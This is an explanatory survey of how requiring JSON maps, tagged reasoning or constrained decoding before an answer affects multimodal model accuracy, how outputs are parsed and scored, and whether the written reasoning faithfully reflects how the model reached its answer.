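# Structured output before the answer: effects on multimodal model accuracy, and what the output shows about a model's reasoning

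## Background: asking a model for structure before its answer

A multimodal model, which many papers call a vision-language model, is a language model that takes images or video as input along with text. Some prompts require the model to write something in a prescribed form before answering, such as a map of a room in JSON (a plain-text notation for data) or reasoning between fixed markers. Researchers and developers do this because they expect better answers or want to see how the model reached them. Whether they get either depends partly on how these models produce text.

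### From an image to a written answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each represented inside the model as a list of numbers. An image must be converted to the same form before the model can use it. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical design from Alibaba. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of features, a small network compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, and the language model takes these tokens as input. In this family of models, each feature covers 16×16 pixels, so an image of 896×896 pixels yields 56×56 = 3,136 features and, after compression, 784 visual tokens (*VTCBench*, 2025).

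The tokens of the question join the visual tokens in one sequence. From there on, as *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains, the process is ordinary language modelling, except that some input tokens are visual and the model generates only text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook, describes the loop: the model computes a probability for every possible next token, one token is selected by sampling or by taking the likeliest, and that token goes onto the end of the context before the next round. *LRCP* (2026) writes the same thing as a product. With visual tokens V, question tokens T and output tokens y₁ to y_L,

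$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid V,T)=\prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V,\,T,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Everything the model has already written therefore becomes input for what it writes next. In this basic loop, it cannot delete a token, but it can add a correction later. V and T also appear in every factor of the product, so the model can use the image directly when it generates the answer, as well as its own earlier text. This makes it hard to tell whether the earlier text affected the answer.

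### Chain of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the name "chain of thought" for the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. They elicited these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt showed only an answer. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Each step was easy because the 3 was already in the context when the model reached the second sum.

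Wei and colleagues also tried prompts that put the reasoning after the answer, and two large Google models then solved about as many school maths problems as with no reasoning. This is expected from the product above, since later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. In another variant, the models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation they needed, and again showed almost no improvement. So extra tokens alone did not explain the gains from reasoning before the answer, at least in those models.

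An explanation that a model gives after its answer may be informative, but it is not a chain of thought, because it cannot have contributed to the answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Thinking in Space*, their paper on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about videos of indoor scenes. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer first and then explain its answer step by step.

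Many current models write chains of thought without being asked, but not all do so reliably. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. Asked how much water is in a mixture of two drinks, the model began with a wrong answer, 16 litres. It reached the correct figure of 15 in its working, but then went through invented steps and returned to 16. The example illustrates the hazard of writing the answer first, because the wrong number was in the context for everything that followed. The researchers chose the problem to bring out a contrast between models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

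### What the intermediate text can look like

Free-form reasoning is a chain of thought with no prescribed form. The prompt may say "Let's think step by step", or nothing.

Tagged reasoning marks where the reasoning begins and ends but leaves its content open. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reasoning model with a template that puts the reasoning between think tags and the answer between answer tags, and deliberately prescribes nothing else. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts the single think section with a layout for multimodal models that requires separate sections for an image description, a rationale, step-by-step reasoning and a final answer. It adopts the single think section because that layout constrains the output less.

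A data structure such as JSON also prescribes what kind of content the model must supply. In their map prompt, Yang and colleagues list the relevant object categories and ask for the centre of each object on a 10×10 grid, written as JSON that pairs each category with its coordinates. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, use a longer version for MindCube, their benchmark of questions about scenes that the model sees from only a few viewpoints. Their "plain" map contains only objects, while their "augmented" map adds the position and direction of every camera. Both groups call the result a cognitive map, a term from psychology for a person's mental layout of a place. Here the term refers only to the written text, and whether anything inside the model corresponds to that text is an open question. Some MindCube prompts combine forms by requiring a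 map, then free-form reasoning, then the answer.

More structured formats let a program check more of the output. With free-form text, a program can do little more than search for the final answer. With tags, it can confirm that the sections exist and extract the answer cleanly. With a JSON map, it can compare each coordinate with the ground-truth map, which is the correct layout from the dataset's annotations. A developer can request the format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format.

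### The chair, the table and the lamp

Suppose the model receives a photograph of a room and this prompt: "Give the positions of the chair, the table and the lamp on a 10×10 grid, as JSON. Then say which is nearer the chair, the table or the lamp." It writes:

```
{"chair": [2, 3], "table": [5, 3], "lamp": [2, 7]}
The table.
```

The first number in each pair is the column and the second is the row. The chair and the table share a row and are 5 − 2 = 3 squares apart. The chair and the lamp share a column and are 7 − 3 = 4 squares apart, so the map implies the answer "table". Suppose too that the annotations put the three objects at these same points, which makes "table" the right answer.

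*Format compliance* means that the output parses and contains the required fields. A program loads the JSON, looks for the three names and checks that each has two whole numbers from 0 to 9. This output passes, but it would also pass with the lamp at [9, 9] or with all three objects on the same square. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested models on extracting information into JSON. Nearly all of them could produce valid JSON, but the best of them filled in the correct values only 83.0% of the time from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of models that take orders, the small model Gemma-2-2B produced valid objects every time under an enforced schema, but only 2.0% of them had the right meaning.

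*Accuracy* measures whether the final answer, here "the table", matches the dataset's answer. It does not depend on the map. One can score the map separately against the ground-truth map, and the two results may differ. Each of the outputs below complies fully with the format.

| Map the model writes | Chair to table | Chair to lamp | Map implies | Model answers | Map | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
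| chair [2,3], table [5,3], lamp [2,7] | 3 | 4 | table | table | correct | right |
| chair [2,3], table [5,3], lamp [2,7] | 3 | 4 | table | lamp | correct | wrong |
| chair [2,3], table [5,3], lamp [9,3] | 3 | 7 | table | table | wrong | right |
| chair [2,3], table [8,3], lamp [2,7] | 6 | 4 | lamp | table | wrong | right |
| chair [2,3], table [8,3], lamp [2,7] | 6 | 4 | lamp | lamp | wrong | wrong |

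In the third row the lamp is in the wrong place, but the error doesn't affect the answer. In the fourth the model's answer is right but contradicts its own map. These combinations are common. In one MindCube test of a small model with no extra training, 41.33% of answers were right but only 7.43% of maps matched the ground truth, so most right answers must have come with a wrong map (though guessing alone would get about a third of the questions right). The same thing happens less often in ordinary chains of thought. When Wei and colleagues read 50 right answers from one model, they found two that were right by coincidence, despite faulty reasoning.

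*Faithfulness* concerns what produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a standard definition by Jacovi and Goldberg from 2020, on which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". To be faithful, the map must at least have played some part in producing the answer. No row in the table shows whether it did. In the first row, the model may have subtracted the coordinates, or it may have judged the distances from the visual tokens, as it would have done with no map. In the last row, the answer is wrong in just the way the map implies, but a single misreading of the photograph could have caused both errors without the map affecting the answer. The contradiction in the fourth row doesn't prove that the model ignored the map, because it could have used the coordinates and made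 an arithmetic error.

Testing whether the answer depends on the written coordinates requires changing them. For example, a researcher can change the table's position in the first output from [5, 3] to [8, 3], leave everything else the same, and let the model continue from the edited text. If the model now answers "lamp", the edit changed the answer. If it still answers "table", that is evidence that the model did not get its answer to this question from the coordinates.

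Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put this in general terms. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning the information that decides the answer travels from P to C to A; in unfaithful reasoning some of it goes straight from P to A. They set three conditions, which carry over to the map with the photograph as part of P:

- The map is *sufficient* if it determines the answer, so that little uncertainty about A remains once C is known (the entropy H(A | C) is low). The chair map passes, since a reader who had never seen the photograph could still work out "table".
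- It is *complete* if, given the map, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer (the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero). It would fail if a sign in the photograph read "the table is closer" and swayed the model without leaving a trace in the JSON.
- It is *necessary* if changing the map changes the answer. Jia and colleagues stress that nobody can establish this from transcripts alone.

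According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a faithful chain of thought can contain errors, because the model itself can reason incorrectly. An incorrect map can therefore be faithful too. The paper counts sound reasoning among the things one may want from a chain of thought, but does not require it for faithfulness. A faithful chain of thought also needs to report only the causally important computations, not every internal one.

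### Two reasons for asking

When Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, they said its benefits included letting a model spend more computation on problems with more steps and offering "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour. They added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

Later work has not always been as cautious. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and used a language model to classify what each assumed about it. By this rough count, 217 papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, rested a central claim or a safety argument on the chain as an account of the model's actual reasoning. The training of DeepSeek's model shows how easily the purposes can be confused. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for right answers and an equally weighted reward for correct use of the tags,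 and justifies the second partly as an aid to interpretability. The tag reward makes the reasoning easier to find, but it doesn't test whether the text between the tags had anything to do with the answer.

Structured output can improve a model's answers without revealing how the model reached them. Suppose that asking for a map raises a model's accuracy by ten points. The model may be reading distances off the map's coordinates. Or naming the relevant objects first may help it pick them out in the image, in which case the coordinates could be any numbers at all. The gain alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A map can also reveal how a model reached its answer while lowering its accuracy. A model that always follows its map, and draws bad maps, will give answers like the one in the last row of the table. Its accuracy would rise if it ignored the map, but the map would then be a worse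 guide to how it answered.

The two are partly connected, though. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If a model fails a kind of question without intermediate text and succeeds with it, that is some reason to think the text matters. How often this happens depends on the task. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that explicit reasoning helps most on problems with a strong compositional or symbolic structure, and that a direct answer does about as well in several other settings. The chair question probably belongs to the second group, since a capable model can answer it directly and has little need for the map it was told to write.

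## How a required format is imposed, parsed and scored

A parser has to read the model's output whether a developer requests a format such as the chair map or enforces it. A scoring rule then determines how to count outputs the parser can't read. The choice of parser and scoring rule can substantially change a model's reported accuracy, even when its answers stay the same.

### From a request to a forced call

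A *format request* is an instruction in the prompt, perhaps with a worked example or a schema (a list of the required fields and the type of each). It doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the format. The model may write the map correctly, introduce it with a sentence that causes a parsing error, or leave out the lamp. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gave text-only problems to six models with downloadable weights and requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Only 55.7% of the outputs were valid, and averages for individual models ranged from 36.1% for SmolLM3-3B to 77.6% for Qwen3-8B.

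Several providers offer a *JSON mode*, which restricts the output to valid JSON but doesn't check the fields. Both `{"lamp": "near the window"}` and an empty pair of braces would pass.

A *schema enforced by constrained decoding* also controls what the object contains. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules defining every permitted string. For the chair map, the schema can require three names, each with two whole numbers from 0 to 9. Once the model has written `{"chair": [2`, only a comma can follow (or a space, if the grammar allows one). A finished output will have the right fields and types, but the output may not finish. When Lee and colleagues enforced their formats, the share of valid outputs rose to 92.2%. An output can still be invalid if it reaches its token limit before the last bracket.

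The prompt still needs to request the format even when a grammar enforces it. Lee and colleagues left out the combination of an enforced grammar and a prompt that never mentions the format because it produced incoherent text. Enforcement now slows generation only modestly. In Verma's (2026) tests in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a JSON constraint slowed it by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

With a *forced function call*, the developer describes a function, say `record_map`, whose arguments are the positions and the answer, and requires the model to call it. If the provider also enforces the schema, the arguments will have the declared types. Forcing also prevents the model from declining the call, which can be a drawback when the function doesn't apply. Verma measured how often small models refrain from calling such a function when they are free to refrain. Qwen3-8B did so 91.5% of the time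 and Mistral-7B 46.0%. Forcing the call would reduce both rates to zero. A required field has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If the schema requires a lamp, the model will report one even when the photograph has none.

None of these methods guarantees that the values are right. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model fill in calendar entries under an enforced function-call schema. Asked for a 30-minute meeting, it produced a valid entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. Of 200 such entries, 104 were wrong, and all 104 had the wrong duration. Verma found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B produced valid function calls every time without enforcement. Adding the schema did not change the share of correct calls, which stayed at 55.5% and 54.5% respectively.

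### The order of the fields

JSON treats the fields of an object as unordered, so a program gets the same data whether the map or the answer comes first. But the order matters while the model is writing, because a map written after the answer can't have contributed to it. A schema with only an answer field, such as the main one Ray tested, doesn't let the model write out its reasoning. Some of the accuracy a model loses under such a schema may be due simply to answering without a chain of thought.

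Lee and colleagues avoided this by putting a reasoning field before the answer field. Text inside such a field is still not quite free-form. Their XML grammar accepts any reasoning without angle brackets, so a model can't write *x* > 0 in the usual way. In JSON, a quotation mark or line break inside a string needs a backslash.

Models that write a separate block of thinking before their visible output can reason there before the format constraint applies, so an answer-first schema should harm their accuracy less. Requesting an order in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, so anyone comparing map-first with answer-first prompts needs to check the order of the outputs.

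### What blocking tokens does to the probabilities

Let p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) be the probability that the model assigns to token xₜ, given everything before it, including the prompt and any image. Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that keep a valid ending possible: a token belongs to Aₜ if at least one valid string begins with the text so far plus that token. Constrained decoding then samples from

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t\in A_t]}{\sum_{y\in A_t}p(y \mid x_{<t})}$$

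The indicator **1**[·] equals 1 for tokens in the set and 0 for all others, so blocked tokens get probability zero. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

One might expect the result to match what the model would produce if it wrote freely and someone threw away the invalid outputs. It generally doesn't. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, take the free-writing version as the proper target. With L as the set of valid strings, they define it over whole strings:

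$$Q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x\in L]}{\sum_{x'\in L}p(x')}$$

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a model starts with token A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1, and the only valid strings are Ax and By. The model writes x after A with probability 0.01, and y after B with probability 0.9.

| String | Model's own probability | Blocking token by token | Aligned distribution |
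|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09 |
| By | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.090 / 0.099 ≈ 0.91 |
| anything else | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

The software blocks neither A nor B at the first step, because both can still lead to a valid string, and the model produces A 90% of the time. After A, only x is valid, so rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. A followed by x therefore makes up 90% of outputs, although the model would produce it less than 1% of the time without the constraint.

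Something similar could happen to the chair map. Suppose the model would put the lamp in column 10, but the schema allows only single digits and each digit is a separate token. The model writes 1, the software blocks the 0, and the resulting output is valid but places the lamp in column 1, on the opposite side of the room. Under the aligned distribution, a 1 would be unlikely because the model would rarely have ended the number there, and a nearby value such as 9 would probably take its place.

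Park and colleagues observed the distortion in a real model. Mixtral-8x7B produced a binary string ending in 1 about 90% of the time when prompted for one. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings starting with 1. The share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%. About half of the outputs began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only four more zeros.

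To sample from the aligned distribution one token at a time, the software would have to weight each token by its prospects:

$$Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;c(x_{\le t})$$

Here c is the probability that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid string. In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, and the products 0.009 and 0.09 give the right proportions. Ordinary blocking in effect sets c to 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely. Nobody can compute c exactly for a real model and grammar, because that would require summing over every possible continuation.

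Several methods address this. Rejection sampling draws complete outputs and discards those that break the constraint (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). It samples from the aligned distribution exactly, but the example above would need about ten attempts for each valid string, and a long output under a strict grammar could need vastly more. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts with ordinary blocking, records how much probability lay on invalid continuations, and lowers its estimates of c with each new sample. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues instead train a small model to predict c from the state of the parser and the candidate token, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the aligned one than ordinary blocking did, measured by KL divergence, a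 standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. It took at most 1.25 times as long as ordinary blocking, whereas Park and colleagues' method took up to 20 times as long. These tests used database queries and a family of logical formulas, not maps.

*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model instead of the sampler. It trains the model with the blocking in place and rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn which early tokens lead to bad endings. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that the mismatch also occurs in speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by checking a draft of several tokens at once.

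For a JSON map, the effect of the distortion depends mostly on what the model would have written without blocking. If the prompt clearly requests JSON and the model would nearly always have produced it validly, c is close to 1 for every token the model is likely to choose, and blocking changes little. Blocking can change the output a great deal when valid strings are rare in the model's free output, so it helps to describe the format in the prompt even when software enforces it.

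### Three scores from the same outputs

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in a requested format. The parser accepts 60 outputs, 45 of which are right. It rejects the other 40, although 20 of them contain the right answer. The model's measured accuracy depends on how the scorer treats the 40 rejected outputs.

| Treatment of outputs that don't parse | Right | Out of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
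| Count them as wrong | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| Leave them out | 45 | 60 | 75% |
| Search their text for an answer | 65 | 100 | 65% |

If the same model gets 70% with free-form output, the format appears to cost 25 points, to gain 5 or to cost 5.

Counting parsing failures as wrong suits a developer whose software can't use an output it can't read, but the resulting score mixes the ability to answer with the ability to format. Leaving failures out is the most likely of the three rules to mislead, because the outputs that parse may come from easier questions, and two models that fail on different questions are scored on different sets. Searching the text for the answer is usually the best way to test whether a format makes a model's answers worse, provided the search is reliable.

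In Ray's results, the conclusion reverses depending on whether right answers in malformed JSON count. Three small models answered two-step arithmetic questions, either with JSON requested in the prompt or with an answer-only schema enforced. When right answers in malformed JSON counted, the models scored 32.2% with the request and 5.3% with the enforced schema, a loss of about 27 points. When only valid objects counted, they scored 3.3% with the request and still 5.3% with the schema, a gain of 2 points. Ray also reports that, across all the tasks, enforcement raised the share of outputs that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%. A developer who monitored only parsing errors would have seen only an improvement.

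Searching a response for its answer can introduce scoring errors. Verma generated one set of responses to school maths problems with Qwen3-8B and scored it with three plausible extraction rules. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in each response and 87.87% when it took the number after a fixed marker. A looser rule that looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

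These errors can also affect one format more than another. Lee and colleagues first scored their competition maths problems with a program, which rejected "10%" where the answer key had "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it had "3,5,7". They then had a language model judge whether each answer was equivalent to the key. In 3.3% of free-form outputs and 10.5% of Markdown outputs, the judge accepted an answer that the program had marked wrong. Switching to the judge cut the average measured loss from structured formats on these problems from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the scoring.

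Multiple-choice letters are easier to extract, and Lee and colleagues kept a program for those. For the chair question, a rule that accepts the right word anywhere in the output would mark nearly every answer right, because even a broken map contains the words "table" and "lamp".

### Outputs that run out of room

Every evaluation limits how many tokens a model may generate, and the software cuts off any output that reaches the limit. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school maths problems. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of the outputs were still incomplete, while at 1,024 almost all of them finished.

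A map written before the answer uses up tokens, so under a tight limit some responses will be cut off before they reach the answer. A direct prompt would have kept those answers, and their loss will look like an effect of the map. An answer-first schema gets the answer written before the cutoff, but the truncated JSON will lack its closing bracket, so a strict scorer will reject it too.

Thinking modes make it easy to overlook outputs that were cut off at the output limit. Verma's first comparison of free-form and JSON output showed an apparent format effect of 27 points, but the free-form score was only 27.2%, from a model that normally gets about 92% of such problems right. Thinking mode was on, and the long reasoning hit the limit before the model reached an answer. With thinking off, the free-form score was 90.9%. Papers that compare formats should report how many outputs reached the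 limit in each condition, since accuracy alone can't rule out this error.

### How often multimodal models comply

*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?* (2025) introduced OSR-Bench, a test on 360° panoramas of synthetic indoor scenes. The prompt specifies a 10×10 JSON map much like the one in the VSI-Bench prompt, but nothing enforces the format. The questions come in a later turn, so a model can still answer if its map fails to parse, and a search for the answer won't pick up words from the map.

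The benchmark also scores the maps. A predicted object counts as a match if it lies within two grid squares of a real object of the same category, and the scorer tries several rotations of the map and keeps the best. Precision is the share of predicted objects that match, and recall is the share of real objects that have a match. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last three rows below come from a later supplement to *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?*.

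| Model | Valid maps | Map F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.50% | 0.267 |
| GPT-4o | 97.50% | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.60% | 0.231 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 92.40% | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 79.15% | 0.212 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.83% | 0.124 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 10.84% | 0.167 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 4.29% | 0.120 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.73% | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-VL-A22B | 94.83% | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.67% | 0.002 |

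The strong models almost always produce valid maps, but those maps are mostly wrong. Enforcing a schema would have made nearly all of the weaker models' maps parse too, without adding any information about where the objects were.

The F1 scores of the weakest models are hard to interpret because the averages probably leave out failed attempts. No single map can score above 1, so if failures counted as zero, LLaVA's average could not exceed its valid share of 0.108, but the reported average is 0.167. If failures are left out, that average describes only about one attempt in nine. Counting them as zero would cut it to about 0.018, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's would barely move from 0.267. The paper attributes much of the F1 gap between models to format failures, but failures can explain the gap only if they lower the score. For Janus-Pro-7B, the paper gives 0.120 in its table and 0.008 in its text,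 and only the lower figure is compatible with counting failures as zero.

It is unclear exactly what OSR-Bench counts as "valid" output. The template in its prompt has each pair of coordinates in round brackets, which JSON doesn't allow, so a model that copied the template exactly would fail a standard JSON parser. Since most models passed, either the benchmark's parser accepts round brackets or the models replaced them with square ones.

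Gemini 3 Flash is much newer than LLaVA and failed for a different reason. It often drew boxes around objects as they appear in the image instead of placing the objects on a top-down map. It answered the counting questions in the same test better than GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-VL did, so its low compliance doesn't indicate general weakness.

Other benchmarks test whether models can extract information into a schema. One of these, *The Structured Output Benchmark*, converts its images and audio to text before the test, so its image score measures how well models extract values from a transcript, not how well they interpret images.

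*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Apple, gives models the images themselves. It pairs about 1,800 screenshots, photographs, documents and charts with JSON schemas, some deeply nested. The main test puts the schema in the prompt but doesn't force the output to follow it. It measures how many outputs are valid under the schema, how many of the expected fields have the right value, and how many outputs have every field right. In the figures below, near matches count as right where the image doesn't state an exact value.

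| Model | Valid under schema | Fields right | Whole output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7% | 73.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 62.7% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 87.2% | 58.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 47.7% | 59.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 16.3% | 39.5% | 6.4% |

Valid output and correct content are only loosely connected. Of Alibaba's two 32B models, the newer one produced valid output barely half as often as the older one, yet got slightly more of the fields right. Deep nesting also reduces validity, at least for small models. The 4B InternVL3.5's validity fell by around 40% on the most deeply nested schemas, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 95%.

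The low scores for whole outputs make the models look worse than they are, because the matching rule rejects many answers that mean the same as the reference in different words. But the scores don't penalise invented extra fields. The reference answers may also favour GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped write them before human experts checked them. All the models in the table date from 2025, and the leading developers have since released stronger ones, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date.

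Feng and colleagues also trained a 3B model on the task. Reinforcement learning with a reward for valid and correct output raised the model's output validity from 58.7% to 72.0%, but the share of correct fields only from 45.6% to 47.1%. Training on 50,000 worked examples raised validity to 85.8% and the share of correct fields to 56.5%.

Finally, they compared the plain prompt with the providers' own structured-output services, on about 1,200 examples whose schemas those services support. The service raised GPT-4o's validity from 92.36% to 99.67% but lowered GPT-5's from 99.67% to 95.02%. Validity also fell for GPT-5-mini and both Gemini 2.5 models. These drops are surprising because the services are meant to guarantee the schema. Truncated outputs or refusals might explain them, but the comparison doesn't separate those out. The share of correct fields was lower with the service for all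 six models, by 1.7 to 5.1 points.

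## What format requirements do to accuracy on text-only tasks

A required format can lower a model's score by making its answers worse, or only by making them harder to read. Most attempts to separate these effects use text-only tasks, where a misread image can't affect the result. The reported effects range from gains of several points to the loss of most of a model's accuracy. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the schema requires and how much the model can reason before it answers.

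### An early result and a rebuttal

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with three kinds of structured output, using five inexpensive models of the time. In the first, the prompt requested JSON, XML or YAML with two fields, reasoning and answer. The second used the provider's JSON mode. In the third, the model answered freely and then converted its answer to the format. The researchers repeated the tests with nine prompt variants because small changes in wording can change scores.

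Models generally scored lower on reasoning tasks when the required format was stricter. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems when the prompt asked for JSON, with and without a schema.

| Model | Free-form | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
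| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Scores varied a lot around these averages. Claude 3 Haiku's score with a schema had a standard deviation of 23 points across prompt variants. About 60% of its JSON outputs on this dataset failed to parse, so formatting failures probably caused much of its apparent loss. Parsing failures can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss of 27 points, because only 0.13% of its JSON outputs failed to parse.

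Some of the worst results came from JSON mode on a task that requires joining the last letters of four names. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response. This meant it answered without a chain of thought, so the order of the fields can explain the loss in accuracy even if JSON itself did no harm.

On classification tasks, however, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode was competitive with free-form output and sometimes better, with a large gain for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction reduces mistakes by narrowing the possible answers. This explanation is uncertain because JSON mode by itself guarantees only valid JSON, not a narrower set of answers. These tasks also need less written working than maths problems, so a format has less to disrupt.

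*Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 blog post by Kurt on behalf of .txt (also written "dottxt"), disputed the findings. The company has a commercial interest in the question because it sells an interface for schema-constrained output, but the post's criticisms are specific enough to check. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task included the instruction "You must use the tool", but it named no tool, gave no schema and didn't mention JSON. The free-form prompt spelled out its format in full.

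Kurt also objected that Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to parse the answers. On one set of recorded free-form outputs, a strict text pattern gave 35% accuracy, Claude gave 57%, and a few looser patterns Kurt wrote by hand gave 61%. The free-form condition had therefore benefited from a second model, which recovered answers such as "AAA R" that simple software would have rejected.

When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output scored slightly higher on all of them, with 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The four-point difference on the last-letter task is only six of 150 questions. Both last-letter conditions also requested JSON, so comparing them measures only the effect of enforcing the format.

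The rebuttal invalidates the JSON-mode result on the last-letter task. It is weaker against GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop in accuracy on the maths problems, where the prompt did describe the schema and nearly all the outputs parsed. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a properly enforced schema and found small differences in both directions. With the schema, it scored 91.7% on the maths problems, compared with 94.6% for free-form output, and 86.1% on the last-letter task, compared with 83.1%.

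### Request and enforcement measured separately

*The Format Tax* (Lee et al., April 2026) investigates where the loss comes from. It defines the tax as accuracy with free-form output minus accuracy with the required format. Lee and colleagues tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. Every schema had a reasoning field before the answer field, and correct answers counted even if the output didn't parse. The table gives average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the models' separate thinking modes off.

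| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
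| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testing them on three tasks in four formats, with enforcement on and off, gives 144 comparisons. Of these, 72 showed a statistically significant loss, 4 a significant gain and 68 neither. Most of the losses were in maths (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic puzzles (26 of 48). Only 7 of the 48 science comparisons were significant in either direction, perhaps partly because that test has fewer questions.

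To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched grammar enforcement on or off. Even when the prompt included the grammar and worked examples, the request alone lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and 36 of those showed it with the request alone.

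Enforcement did more harm in some combinations of format, task and model than the averages show. On the maths problems, asking for JSON lowered the six open models' accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 4.3. SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points from the request alone and 22.8 with enforcement. This may be partly because mathematical notation often uses backslashes, which the model has to double in JSON.

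### Shorter working and lost answers

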